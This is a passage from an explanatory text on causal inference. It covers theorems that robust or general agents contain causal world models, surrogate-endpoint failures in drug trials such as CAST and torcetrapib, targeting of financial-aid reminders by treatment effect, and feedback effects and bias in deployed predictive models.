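The mixtures matter because a false causal belief may lead to little regret under a single intervention. Suppose an agent thinks that pushing the needle down raises the chance of a storm to 0.66, when the chance actually stays at 0.31. The agent carries an umbrella whenever someone pushes the needle. Its loss is 1, and the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 0.93, so its regret is only 0.07. Now suppose that someone pushes the needle with probability 0.51 and prevents storms the rest of the time. The agent puts the chance of a storm just above one third and still carries the umbrella. The real chance is 0.16, so the expected loss from leaving the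 umbrella at home is about 0.47, and the regret rises to 0.53.

The example also shows why the error grows with regret. If the agent's regret can be as high as δ, it might switch decisions at any point where the two decisions' losses differ by at most δ. The outsider's estimate could be anywhere from 0.8/(1 + δ) to 0.8/(1 − δ), which is 0.76 to 0.84 for δ = 0.05. With that much error, the outsider could not detect the causal link if pressure changed the chance of a storm by only a percentage point or two.

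These theorems are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because a record of good choices under interventions is already information about interventions. The agent must have got its causal knowledge from somewhere, such as experiments or built-in assumptions. Richens and Everitt conclude that if the training data don't identify the causal model, no training method can guarantee this kind of adaptability.

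One example is a classifier trained on features X and labels Y, where Y causes X. The training data might reveal the joint distribution perfectly without revealing which variable causes the other. Unlabelled examples from the new setting can reveal the causal direction. If an intervention on Y changes the distribution of X, Y must affect X.

### How far the assumptions reach

The qualification "almost all decision tasks" excludes cases where a variable affects the outcome without affecting which decision is best. In Richens and Everitt's example, one variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. An agent that maximises average utility can ignore that variable, so its choices reveal nothing about it. These cases have probability zero if the environment's probabilities and utilities are drawn from a smooth distribution. That assumption may not hold for designed systems,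 which can be built to make influences cancel. A good thermostat, for example, keeps the outdoor temperature from affecting the indoor temperature.

The theorems also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This is true of carrying an umbrella and of most classification tasks, but not of treating a patient or driving a car. Richens and Everitt expected the assumption could be dropped. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves and uses tools, and applies it to tasks with a sequence of decisions and partial information about the environment.

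A more serious limitation is the number of changes the agent must handle. The theorems require low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including hidden ones, and no real system has been tested that widely. An agent that does well in a dozen new settings may still have a wrong causal model of the needle if nobody interfered with the needle in those settings. Richens and Everitt expect that agents which handle fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't specify how much.

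The theorems show that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, not that the agent contains a separate model that it uses. A program that decides whether to carry an umbrella could follow the rule "carry it if q is above 0.417". Someone who knows how bad each outcome is can work out the probability 0.8 from this rule, but the program never has to store or calculate it. To find out whether a network uses such a model internally, researchers have to look at its activations.

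### Agents that pursue many goals

A related theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that can achieve many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Its transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent sees the state and receives goals with steps to complete in order. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

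Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An outsider can then estimate each transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most:

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If P = 0.8, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, if it maintains that rate up to depth 901. An agent therefore needs accurate information about the environment to succeed at long tasks, even if it succeeds only rarely.

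As in the umbrella example, the proof relies on finding a switching point. Suppose a robot's push moves a block with probability 0.8. The robot's goal is to commit to one of two outcomes with its first action, either "at most k pushes work" or "more than k pushes work", and then achieve it in 100 pushes. An ideal robot chooses "more than k" for every k up to 79 and "at most k" from 80 onwards, so we can infer from the switching point that about 80% of pushes work.

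By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. They also tested their method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the guaranteed bound useless. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on uniformly good performance, at least in small environments.

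The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the whole state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half. Otherwise an agent could choose between the two options by flipping a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each with only two alternatives, are enough to recover the transition probabilities from an agent that doesn't randomise.

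The result for partial observation is weaker than it sounds. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent's first choice contains all its knowledge of the environment. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random until it has happened to make enough attempts, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying environment. The proof also doesn't penalize delay, and a deadline might change the result.

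### Why a transition model can leave causes undetermined

A transition model predicts what will follow an action, but it may not be a complete causal model, because it can leave open how variables affect one another within a single time step. Suppose a weather station's state consists of the pressure and the needle position, recorded once an hour, and the needle responds to pressure within seconds. The transition model gives the probability of each combination of pressure and needle position an hour later. Almost any such set of probabilities is consistent with either variable causing the other, as Richens and colleagues point out for the general case.

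An agent can use this transition model to plan for any goal involving pressure and needle positions without knowing which variable moves the other, as long as its available actions stay the same. If someone then pins the needle down, the agent needs to know whether the pressure will change, and the model doesn't contain the answer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

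Which information is missing depends on the list of actions and the length of the time step. If pushing the needle were one of the agent's actions, the model would include its effect on pressure. If the station recorded its readings every second, the needle's delay might reveal the direction of causation, provided no hidden variable affected both.

A model learned from someone else's records can be wrong even about the effects of the agent's own actions. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, set out when P(s′ | s, a) gives the effect of choosing action a, and the conditions are the same as for back-door adjustment with the recorded state as the adjustment set. Suppose a robot learns from recordings of a human driver who brakes on ice, but the recordings don't show the ice. Braking will then predict skidding, and a robot that plans with this model may avoid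 braking on a dry road.

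## Randomised trials of interventions chosen by correlation

The robot that learned to avoid braking could correct its mistake by braking at random moments and recording what happened, because its braking would then not depend on whether there was ice. Medical researchers do much the same in randomised trials, where chance decides whether each patient gets a drug or a placebo.

Trials that count deaths are slow and expensive, because most patients survive whichever pill they take. Researchers therefore often use a surrogate endpoint, something quick to measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Many surrogates began as correlates that predicted disease in records of untreated patients. Let T be 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for patients on placebo, X the surrogate, Y the risk of the outcome and Z the patient's underlying health:

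$$X = aT + Z + \varepsilon_X,\qquad Y = \beta X + \gamma Z + cT + \varepsilon_Y$$

The drug changes the surrogate by a, which changes the risk by aβ. The term c covers everything the drug does to the risk by other routes. Random assignment makes T independent of Z, so a trial measures:

$$\text{effect of the drug} = a\beta + c$$

Records of untreated patients contain no information about c, and the slope in those records mixes β with the influence of Z. A drug can therefore improve the surrogate and still do nothing for patients because β is zero, or harm them because c is large. A single trial measures only the sum, so it can show that a drug fails but not why.

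### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In 1987 researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives.

CAST enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. The *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 2,309 people had entered the first phase by the end of March 1989. Doctors tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient in that phase and checked the result with a portable heart monitor. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). The investigators randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo, so if the drugs failed to save lives,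 the reason would not be a failure to suppress this surrogate.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Doctors had hoped the drugs would prevent nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, but there were 33 of these events on the drugs and 9 on placebo.

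The investigators stopped giving patients either drug. A summary by NEJM Clinician gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A second trial, CAST-II, tested moricizine. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that this trial also ended early because deaths and cardiac arrests were more common on the drug.

A doctor could easily have missed the extra deaths. The preliminary figures imply that among 40 such patients, about three would die within ten months on the drugs and about one without them. Meanwhile, the heart monitor would suggest that the treatment was working.

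CAST fits the pattern in which an action does harm by a second path. The trial doesn't show whether the extra beats were themselves dangerous. Damaged heart muscle might cause both the beats and the sudden deaths, in which case β is zero. Or the beats might do some harm, so that suppressing them helped, but the drugs' other effects outweighed that benefit. The agreement among the results for the three drugs doesn't settle this, because all three act on the heart's electrical signals in a similar way and could share the same harmful effect.

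There is also some dispute about which patients the result applies to. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarred heart muscle and a continuing shortage of blood to it. Most CAST patients had recently had a heart attack, but only 19% had had a procedure to open their arteries, and another 19% had had bypass surgery. Guidelines later extended the warning to patients with other kinds of heart disease and to related drugs that CAST had not tested. The reappraisal calls this an overgeneralisation, but the lack of trials in those patients doesn't show that the drugs are safe for them.

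A smaller trial of another heart rhythm drug, lorcainide, shows how a surrogate measure can improve while more patients die. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that researchers gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. By the sixth week, nine patients on lorcainide and one on placebo had died. Heart recordings from that week showed severe arrhythmias in 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available and in 13 of the 34 placebo patients. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug, but noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

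The recordings left out everyone who had died or dropped out, including half of the lorcainide group. If the patients who died had the worst arrhythmias, the survivors would have healthier recordings even if the drug prevented no arrhythmias. Assignment was random, but being available in week six was a collider because it depended on both the drug and the state of the patient's heart.

### HDL cholesterol and torcetrapib

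People whose blood carries more cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles tend to have fewer heart attacks, and people with more in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles tend to have more. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL, so both correlations suggested a benefit. Instead, the drug increased cardiovascular events and deaths. Daniel Rader, senior author of the first published paper on torcetrapib, told the medical journal JCI that there were legitimate doubts about how much it would help, but he had not expected this result.

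*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial of 15,067 patients. All took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers LDL cholesterol, and a randomly chosen group also took torcetrapib. After a year, the torcetrapib group's HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and its LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%.

Cardiovascular events nevertheless became more common. The hazard ratio, the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate without it, was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but stopped after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Clinician.

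Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium, and raised sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The rise in blood pressure seemed the most likely explanation for at least some of the deaths, but the American College of Cardiology (ACC) reports in *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure rose less. Barter and colleagues found more deaths among treated patients with large falls in potassium or large rises in bicarbonate.

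These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the trial's main result, because nobody assigned patients to a large or small change in blood pressure or potassium. A failing heart, for example, might be unable to raise blood pressure much, which would make a large rise look protective. Barter and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was unknown and that blocking CETP might itself be harmful.

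The trial also left open whether HDL protects the heart, since it measured only aβ + c. Geneticists can estimate β separately with a method called Mendelian randomisation. Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes one on to a child at random. If a variant of a gene raises HDL, inheriting it is like being assigned at birth to a treatment that raises HDL. The child's later diet and illnesses can't affect the assignment. If the variant affects heart attacks only through HDL, then:

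$$\beta = \frac{\text{effect of the variant on heart attack risk}}{\text{effect of the variant on HDL}}$$

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) used a variant of the endothelial lipase gene to test whether HDL protects against heart attacks. The analysis covered 20 studies, with 20,913 heart attack patients and 95,407 controls. The paper also tested a score built from 14 common variants. Neither analysis supported a protective effect. HealthDay reported that genetic mechanisms for high HDL do not reduce heart attack risk.

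A gene can affect the heart by other routes, just as a drug can, so the method requires the variant's c to be zero. Using several variants makes a misleading result less likely, because their side effects would have to cancel the benefit of HDL by chance. The finding concerns the amount of cholesterol in HDL, so changing what the particles do might still help. But it suggests that much of the correlation comes from causes that affect both HDL and the heart. If so, raising HDL did little or nothing for the heart, and torcetrapib's other effects did the harm.

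Drug companies kept working on CETP inhibitors, but with LDL as the surrogate. Buzby (2025), in *CETP inhibition may fill treatment gaps for patients with uncontrolled LDL*, reports on a conference talk suggesting that these drugs may help high-risk patients who can't reach their LDL targets.

### Lipoprotein(a) and the timing of treatment

Genetic evidence for a cause doesn't guarantee that treatment will work. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a particle similar to LDL, and people who inherit high levels of it have more heart attacks. *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026) notes that human genetics had long supported Lp(a) as a cause of cardiovascular disease. The first large trial of a drug aimed at Lp(a) reported its results in November 2026. In the trial, 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and Lp(a) of at least 70 mg/dL received either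 the drug pelacarsen or a placebo.

Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but it did not delay major cardiovascular events. In SMC España's *Presentan los resultados fallidos del primer ensayo clínico* (2026), the cardiologist Almudena Castro Conde gives event rates of 12.3% on the drug and 12.1% on placebo after almost five years. Patients with the highest Lp(a) did not benefit either.

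Castro's explanation is that having high Lp(a) from birth is very different from lowering it at 60, when plaque has already formed in the arteries. The genetic studies estimate the effect of low Lp(a) for life, whereas the trial tested lowering it later in life. If damage builds up in proportion to years of exposure, and low Lp(a) from birth to age 65 prevents 26% of heart attacks, then five years of treatment starting at 60 would remove a thirteenth of the exposure and prevent about 2%. This trial could not have distinguished an effect that small from zero.

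That can't be the whole explanation, because lowering LDL late in life does help within a few years. Ray, who has led several trials of lipid drugs, suggests that Lp(a) may affect how stable plaque is rather than how much there is. Ray still considers Lp(a) a cause, but thinks lowering it may help only in some circumstances, such as when other risk factors are uncontrolled. A harmful side effect could also have cancelled a real benefit, though Castro notes that serious adverse events were slightly rarer on pelacarsen than on placebo.

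All these explanations were proposed after the result, and testing them will require trials in other patients, particularly people who have not yet had a heart attack or stroke. Castro thinks genetics is better at ruling targets out than at showing which will work, and the HDL and Lp(a) results fit this view. If a lifelong difference in a variable has no effect, a few years of treatment probably won't either, but if it does have an effect, correcting it at 60 may still be too late.

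### LDL cholesterol as a surrogate that held up

Ray told Campbell that lowering LDL by five different pathways has reduced cardiovascular events. This is much stronger evidence than one successful drug. Each pathway has its own value of c, so if LDL itself did nothing, the drugs for all five pathways would need beneficial side effects. Those side effects would also have to increase with the size of the LDL reduction, since Ray's rule of thumb is that events fall by 22% for each reduction of 38 mg/dL.

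A trial from 2025 gives a way to check the rule. It tested evolocumab, an antibody that blocks PCSK9, a protein that limits how much LDL the liver can remove from the blood. The patients were at high risk but had never had a heart attack or stroke. In a substudy, median LDL at 48 weeks was 45 mg/dL on evolocumab and 109 on placebo, according to the ACC's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). If the benefit compounds, Ray's rule implies a hazard ratio of:

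$$0.78^{(109-45)/38} \approx 0.66$$

This would be 34% fewer events. The ACC's *Effect of Evolocumab in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports that 336 patients on evolocumab had a heart attack or stroke, or died of coronary disease, compared with 443 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.75 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.86), so the predicted ratio of 0.66 is barely inside the interval. For a broader outcome that also counts procedures to restore blood flow, the hazard ratio was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.89), further from the prediction. The prediction based on LDL was right that the drug would help but overstated the benefit, perhaps partly because the average difference in LDL over the whole trial was smaller than at 48 weeks.

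A good surrogate can still mislead about a particular drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about a quarter in patients whose doctors were aiming for a level below 100 mg/dL. For a patient starting at 100, Ray's rule predicts about 15% fewer events, but patients who took the drug in the trial had 25% more. The drug's other effects must have outweighed whatever benefit came from lowering LDL.

This matters for enlicitide, a PCSK9 inhibitor pill approved in July 2026 before any trial had measured its effect on heart attacks or deaths. In two trials with 3,207 adults on statins, it lowered LDL by about 56% and 59%. Ray argues that this fall in LDL will bring the benefit, because enlicitide interferes with the same protein as antibodies that already reduce events. The argument is much stronger than the one for torcetrapib, since β is well established and other drugs have tested the same target. But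 c remains uncertain for this molecule, and only an outcome trial can measure it.

### Choosing which students to remind

Organisations often use machine learning in these decisions to choose whom to treat when they can't treat everyone. Many rank people by their predicted risk of a bad outcome, because they can train a risk model on past records without running an experiment. The alternative, as in the job-training example, is to rank people by estimated treatment effect.

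Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, compared the two ways of choosing in an experiment with over 53,000 community-college students in New York. Students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. The City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 randomly assigned students who had not renewed by February to one of two groups. One group received only the college's usual emails. The other also received emails and texts that, for example, told students where to get help or warned them that they might pay more for college if they didn't renew. The outcome was whether a student renewed by the priority deadline of 30 June.

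The 2017 experiment covered 25,167 students, half of whom got the reminders. The share applying on time rose by 6.4 percentage points, from 37% to 43%. In 2018 the researchers included 40,638 students and sent reminders to 86% of them, and the share rose by 12.1 points, from 38% to 50%. (The yearly samples add up to more than 53,000, presumably because some students took part in both.)

To find out who benefited most, Athey and colleagues estimated the treatment effect for each kind of student:

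$$\tau(x)=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X=x]$$

x stands for a student's recorded characteristics, such as age, grades and credits earned. Y(1) is whether the student applies on time with reminders, and Y(0) is whether the student does so without them. Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average difference between Y(1) and Y(0) by comparing similar students who did and did not get reminders.

They used a causal forest, which averages 3,000 decision trees. Each tree splits people into groups with different treatment effects, rather than different outcomes as an ordinary decision tree does. For 2017 the estimated effects ranged from about 0 to 15 points. The effects did differ between students, but the estimates exaggerated the differences. Depending on the year and method, a 10-point gap between two students' estimated effects corresponded to a true gap of about 6 to 8 points on average.

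The researchers then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had sent reminders to only half the students. They didn't need a new experiment, because each student had had a one-half chance of getting a reminder, so about half the students had by luck been treated as any given policy would have treated them. The basic method is to count each of these matching students twice and leave out the rest. The researchers used a refined version of this method and tested every policy on students whose data they had not used to build it.

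| Which half gets reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply on time | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Students with the highest effects in the causal forest | About 68% |
| Students with intermediate chances first, low chances last | About 75% |

Reminding the students who seemed to need it most did considerably worse than choosing at random. A text message was probably not enough to get many of these students to apply, even though they had the most room to improve. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders began, for example, responded less than those still enrolled. The opposite policy, reminding the students most likely to apply, worked well, and beat the causal forest when the university could remind a large share of students.

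The best policy came from a simple model. It takes a prediction of each student's chance of applying without reminders and assumes that reminders multiply the odds of applying by the same factor for everyone:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\alpha(x)+\beta t$$

Here t is 1 for students who get reminders and 0 otherwise, α(x) comes from the prediction, and β is now the effect of the reminders on the log-odds. With β = 0.3, a student's chance of applying would rise from 5% to 6.6%, from 50% to 57.4%, or from 90% to 92.4%. The student who starts at 50% gains most because the same change in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%.

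This model beat the causal forest, despite its much cruder assumption about treatment effects, because estimates of those effects are noisy. In a group of 100 reminded and 100 unreminded students, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is larger than most of the real differences in effect between groups. A group's chance of applying without reminders is easier to estimate and usually varies more between groups. The simple model needs the experiment only to estimate how that chance relates to the effect.

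Athey and colleagues checked this in simulations based on the same data. The simple model did best when the effects varied little between students, but the forest did better when they varied three times as much as it had estimated. With half as many students, the effects had to vary even more for the forest to do better. A model that combined the forest's estimates with the predicted chances performed well in both conditions.

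Reminders are cheap, and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged anyone, so a college that can afford it should remind everyone. The ranking matters when a treatment is expensive or staff have limited time. The experiment also measured whether students applied on time, which is a surrogate for the aid's purpose of helping them stay in college. There is some evidence that it is a good surrogate, as Athey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which text messages encouraging aid applications also led more students to stay in college.

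### When predicted risk is a good enough guide

Whether to treat the people at highest risk depends on how the treatment effect changes with risk. If a blood pressure drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a fifth, a 30% risk falls by 6 percentage points and a 5% risk falls by only 1. Ranking patients by risk is then the same as ranking them by benefit. But if some high-risk patients have arteries too damaged for the drug to help, the two rankings differ. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023) compared these two ways of choosing patients for blood pressure treatment, calling them the "high-risk" and "high-benefit" approaches.

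Customer retention is closer to the student reminders. Companies often predict which customers are about to leave and offer them a discount, but some of those customers have already decided to leave. Athey and colleagues describe Ascarza (2018) as an early comparison between targeting customers by their predicted risk of leaving and targeting them by estimated treatment effect. They report that targeting by risk did considerably worse, and that later marketing studies found similar results.

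Haushofer and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of choosing households for cash transfers: by how poor they are, and by how much the money would change their situation. Suppose a transfer raises a very poor family's monthly spending by $20 and a slightly richer family's by $40, because the richer family can invest it in a shop. A programme that wants the largest total increase should choose the richer family, but one that gives more weight to the worst off might still choose the poorer family, even with perfect knowledge of both effects.

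Even when the largest total effect is the goal, targeting by estimated effects isn't always best. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) showed that targeting by predicted outcomes can do better when the effect estimates are noisy. A simple calculation shows why. Let m be the average treatment effect, σ its standard deviation across people, and ρ the correlation between people's scores and their true effects. If scores and effects follow bell curves, the average effect in the half with the highest scores is about:

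$$m + 0.8\,\rho\,\sigma$$

The best score is therefore the one that correlates most strongly with the true effects, whether or not it was designed to estimate them. If m = 6.4 points and σ = 3 points, treating the half with the highest true effects would give 69% of the benefit of treating everyone. If the effect estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 6 points, their correlation with the true effects is only 0.45, and using them to choose which half to treat gives 58% of the benefit. A risk prediction that doesn't estimate the treatment's effects, but has a correlation of 0.6 with them, gives 61%.

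If that correlation is −0.6, the same prediction gives only 39%, which is worse than choosing at random. Researchers can't determine the sign from records of untreated people. Before the New York experiment, they could reasonably have expected the largest effect either among the students least likely to apply or among those most likely to. Finding out which group responds more takes far less data than estimating an effect for every kind of student. With differences as large as those in 2017, an experiment on about 10,000 students would probably have been enough.

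## Predictive systems observed in use

The New York researchers could compare ways of choosing students because reminders were assigned at random. Most organisations start using a predictive model without running an experiment. Afterwards they have a record of the predictions and the outcomes, and sometimes of what people did in between.

### Low risk because of the treatment

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher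 risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than those without. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate to below the average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

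Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% die at home, while 11% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly give asthma patients a risk of 5%. If the hospital then sent its lowest-risk patients home, asthma patients would be among the first sent, and 25% of them would die. Asthma did lead to fewer deaths, through the care it prompted, so this mistake doesn't require a confounder. But the hospital was deciding whether to provide that care, so it needed P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is 25%, while the model estimated P(death | asthma).

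The project never used the neural networks on patients. It chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern but stored it as a visible weight that someone could correct. The researchers could also have repaired the networks' handling of asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, the networks might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk because doctors treated them aggressively.

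Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up one curve per feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or past chest pain. The researchers suspect that the latter two groups, like the asthma patients, got earlier or more intensive care.

Correcting the weight requires information that the records may lack. Setting the weight to zero in the example would give asthma patients a risk of about 11%, still less than half their true risk of 25% at home. If hardly any asthma patients went home, that 25% would have to come from medical knowledge, because an experiment would rarely be ethical. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original, uncorrected model a good one for health insurers, who want to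 forecast outcomes under existing care.

### How a harmful model can look more accurate

Once a model guides treatment, it changes the outcomes that people later use to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of the side effects, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping.

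Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumours:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

For a model that sorts patients into two groups, the AUC is the average of two proportions: the share of survivors it placed in the better group and the share of deaths it placed in the worse group. These were 60/100 and 60/100 before the change, giving an AUC of 0.60, and 60/80 and 80/120 after it, giving about 0.71. The model looks more accurate even though twenty more patients die, because the gap in death rates between the groups has widened.

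Conversely, a model's measured accuracy can fall because the model helps. Suppose 30 of 100 people rated high-risk and 10 of 100 rated low-risk would have heart attacks, and a drug given to the high-risk group cuts its heart attacks from 30 to 15. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. Checking calibration would detect a change in both examples, but it would not show whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a model calibrated on past records changes who gets treated, it stays calibrated only if the treatment makes no difference to the patients affected. A hospital that insisted on unchanged calibration would therefore reject any model that improved outcomes by changing treatment.

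In these simple cases, someone who knows the earlier policy can use the change in AUC to detect harm. If everyone used to get radiotherapy but now only patients with slow-growing tumours do, only the other patients' outcomes can have changed, so a higher AUC means those outcomes got worse. This inference requires that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, and that nothing else changed. The paper supports its proofs with simulations, not patient records, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. It does cite a real practice with the same structure, in which doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are expected to do badly.

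Coma care is a more extreme case. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) describe patients who die after doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The prediction then counts as correct even if the patient would have recovered. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients who were treated despite a poor forecast. But doctors may have continued treating those patients because they saw signs of recovery that nobody recorded, which would make treatment look more effective than it is.

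A rule can also stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies an artificial lung to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If artificial lungs improve, the hospital won't learn that these patients could now benefit, because none of them receive one.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

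A model can misdirect help by predicting the wrong outcome, even when it does not affect anyone's treatment. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used one at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

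The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, without using race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to the way patients and doctors interact. A perfect prediction of cost would have had the same bias, so more data or a better learning method would not have removed it.

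The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real model would have to predict. When the researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions.

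The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgement had done much less to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled at the hospital, and would have made up 18.3% if it had enrolled patients at random within each level of risk.

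These records show that patients with equal scores were not equally ill, but they don't show which patients gain most from the programme. Health systems assume that the sickest do, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that this assumption turns a question about treatment effects into one about prediction. The new label measures need better but leaves the assumption untested.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

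From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, family income and school size, and labelled each student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) reports an AUC of 0.80 for its predictions on about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

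To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to a student's predicted chance of graduating, and labelled the student high risk if the total, u, was below 0.785. Students at 0.784 and 0.786 are nearly alike, but only the first get the high-risk label. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off, a jump in graduation there measures the label's effect:

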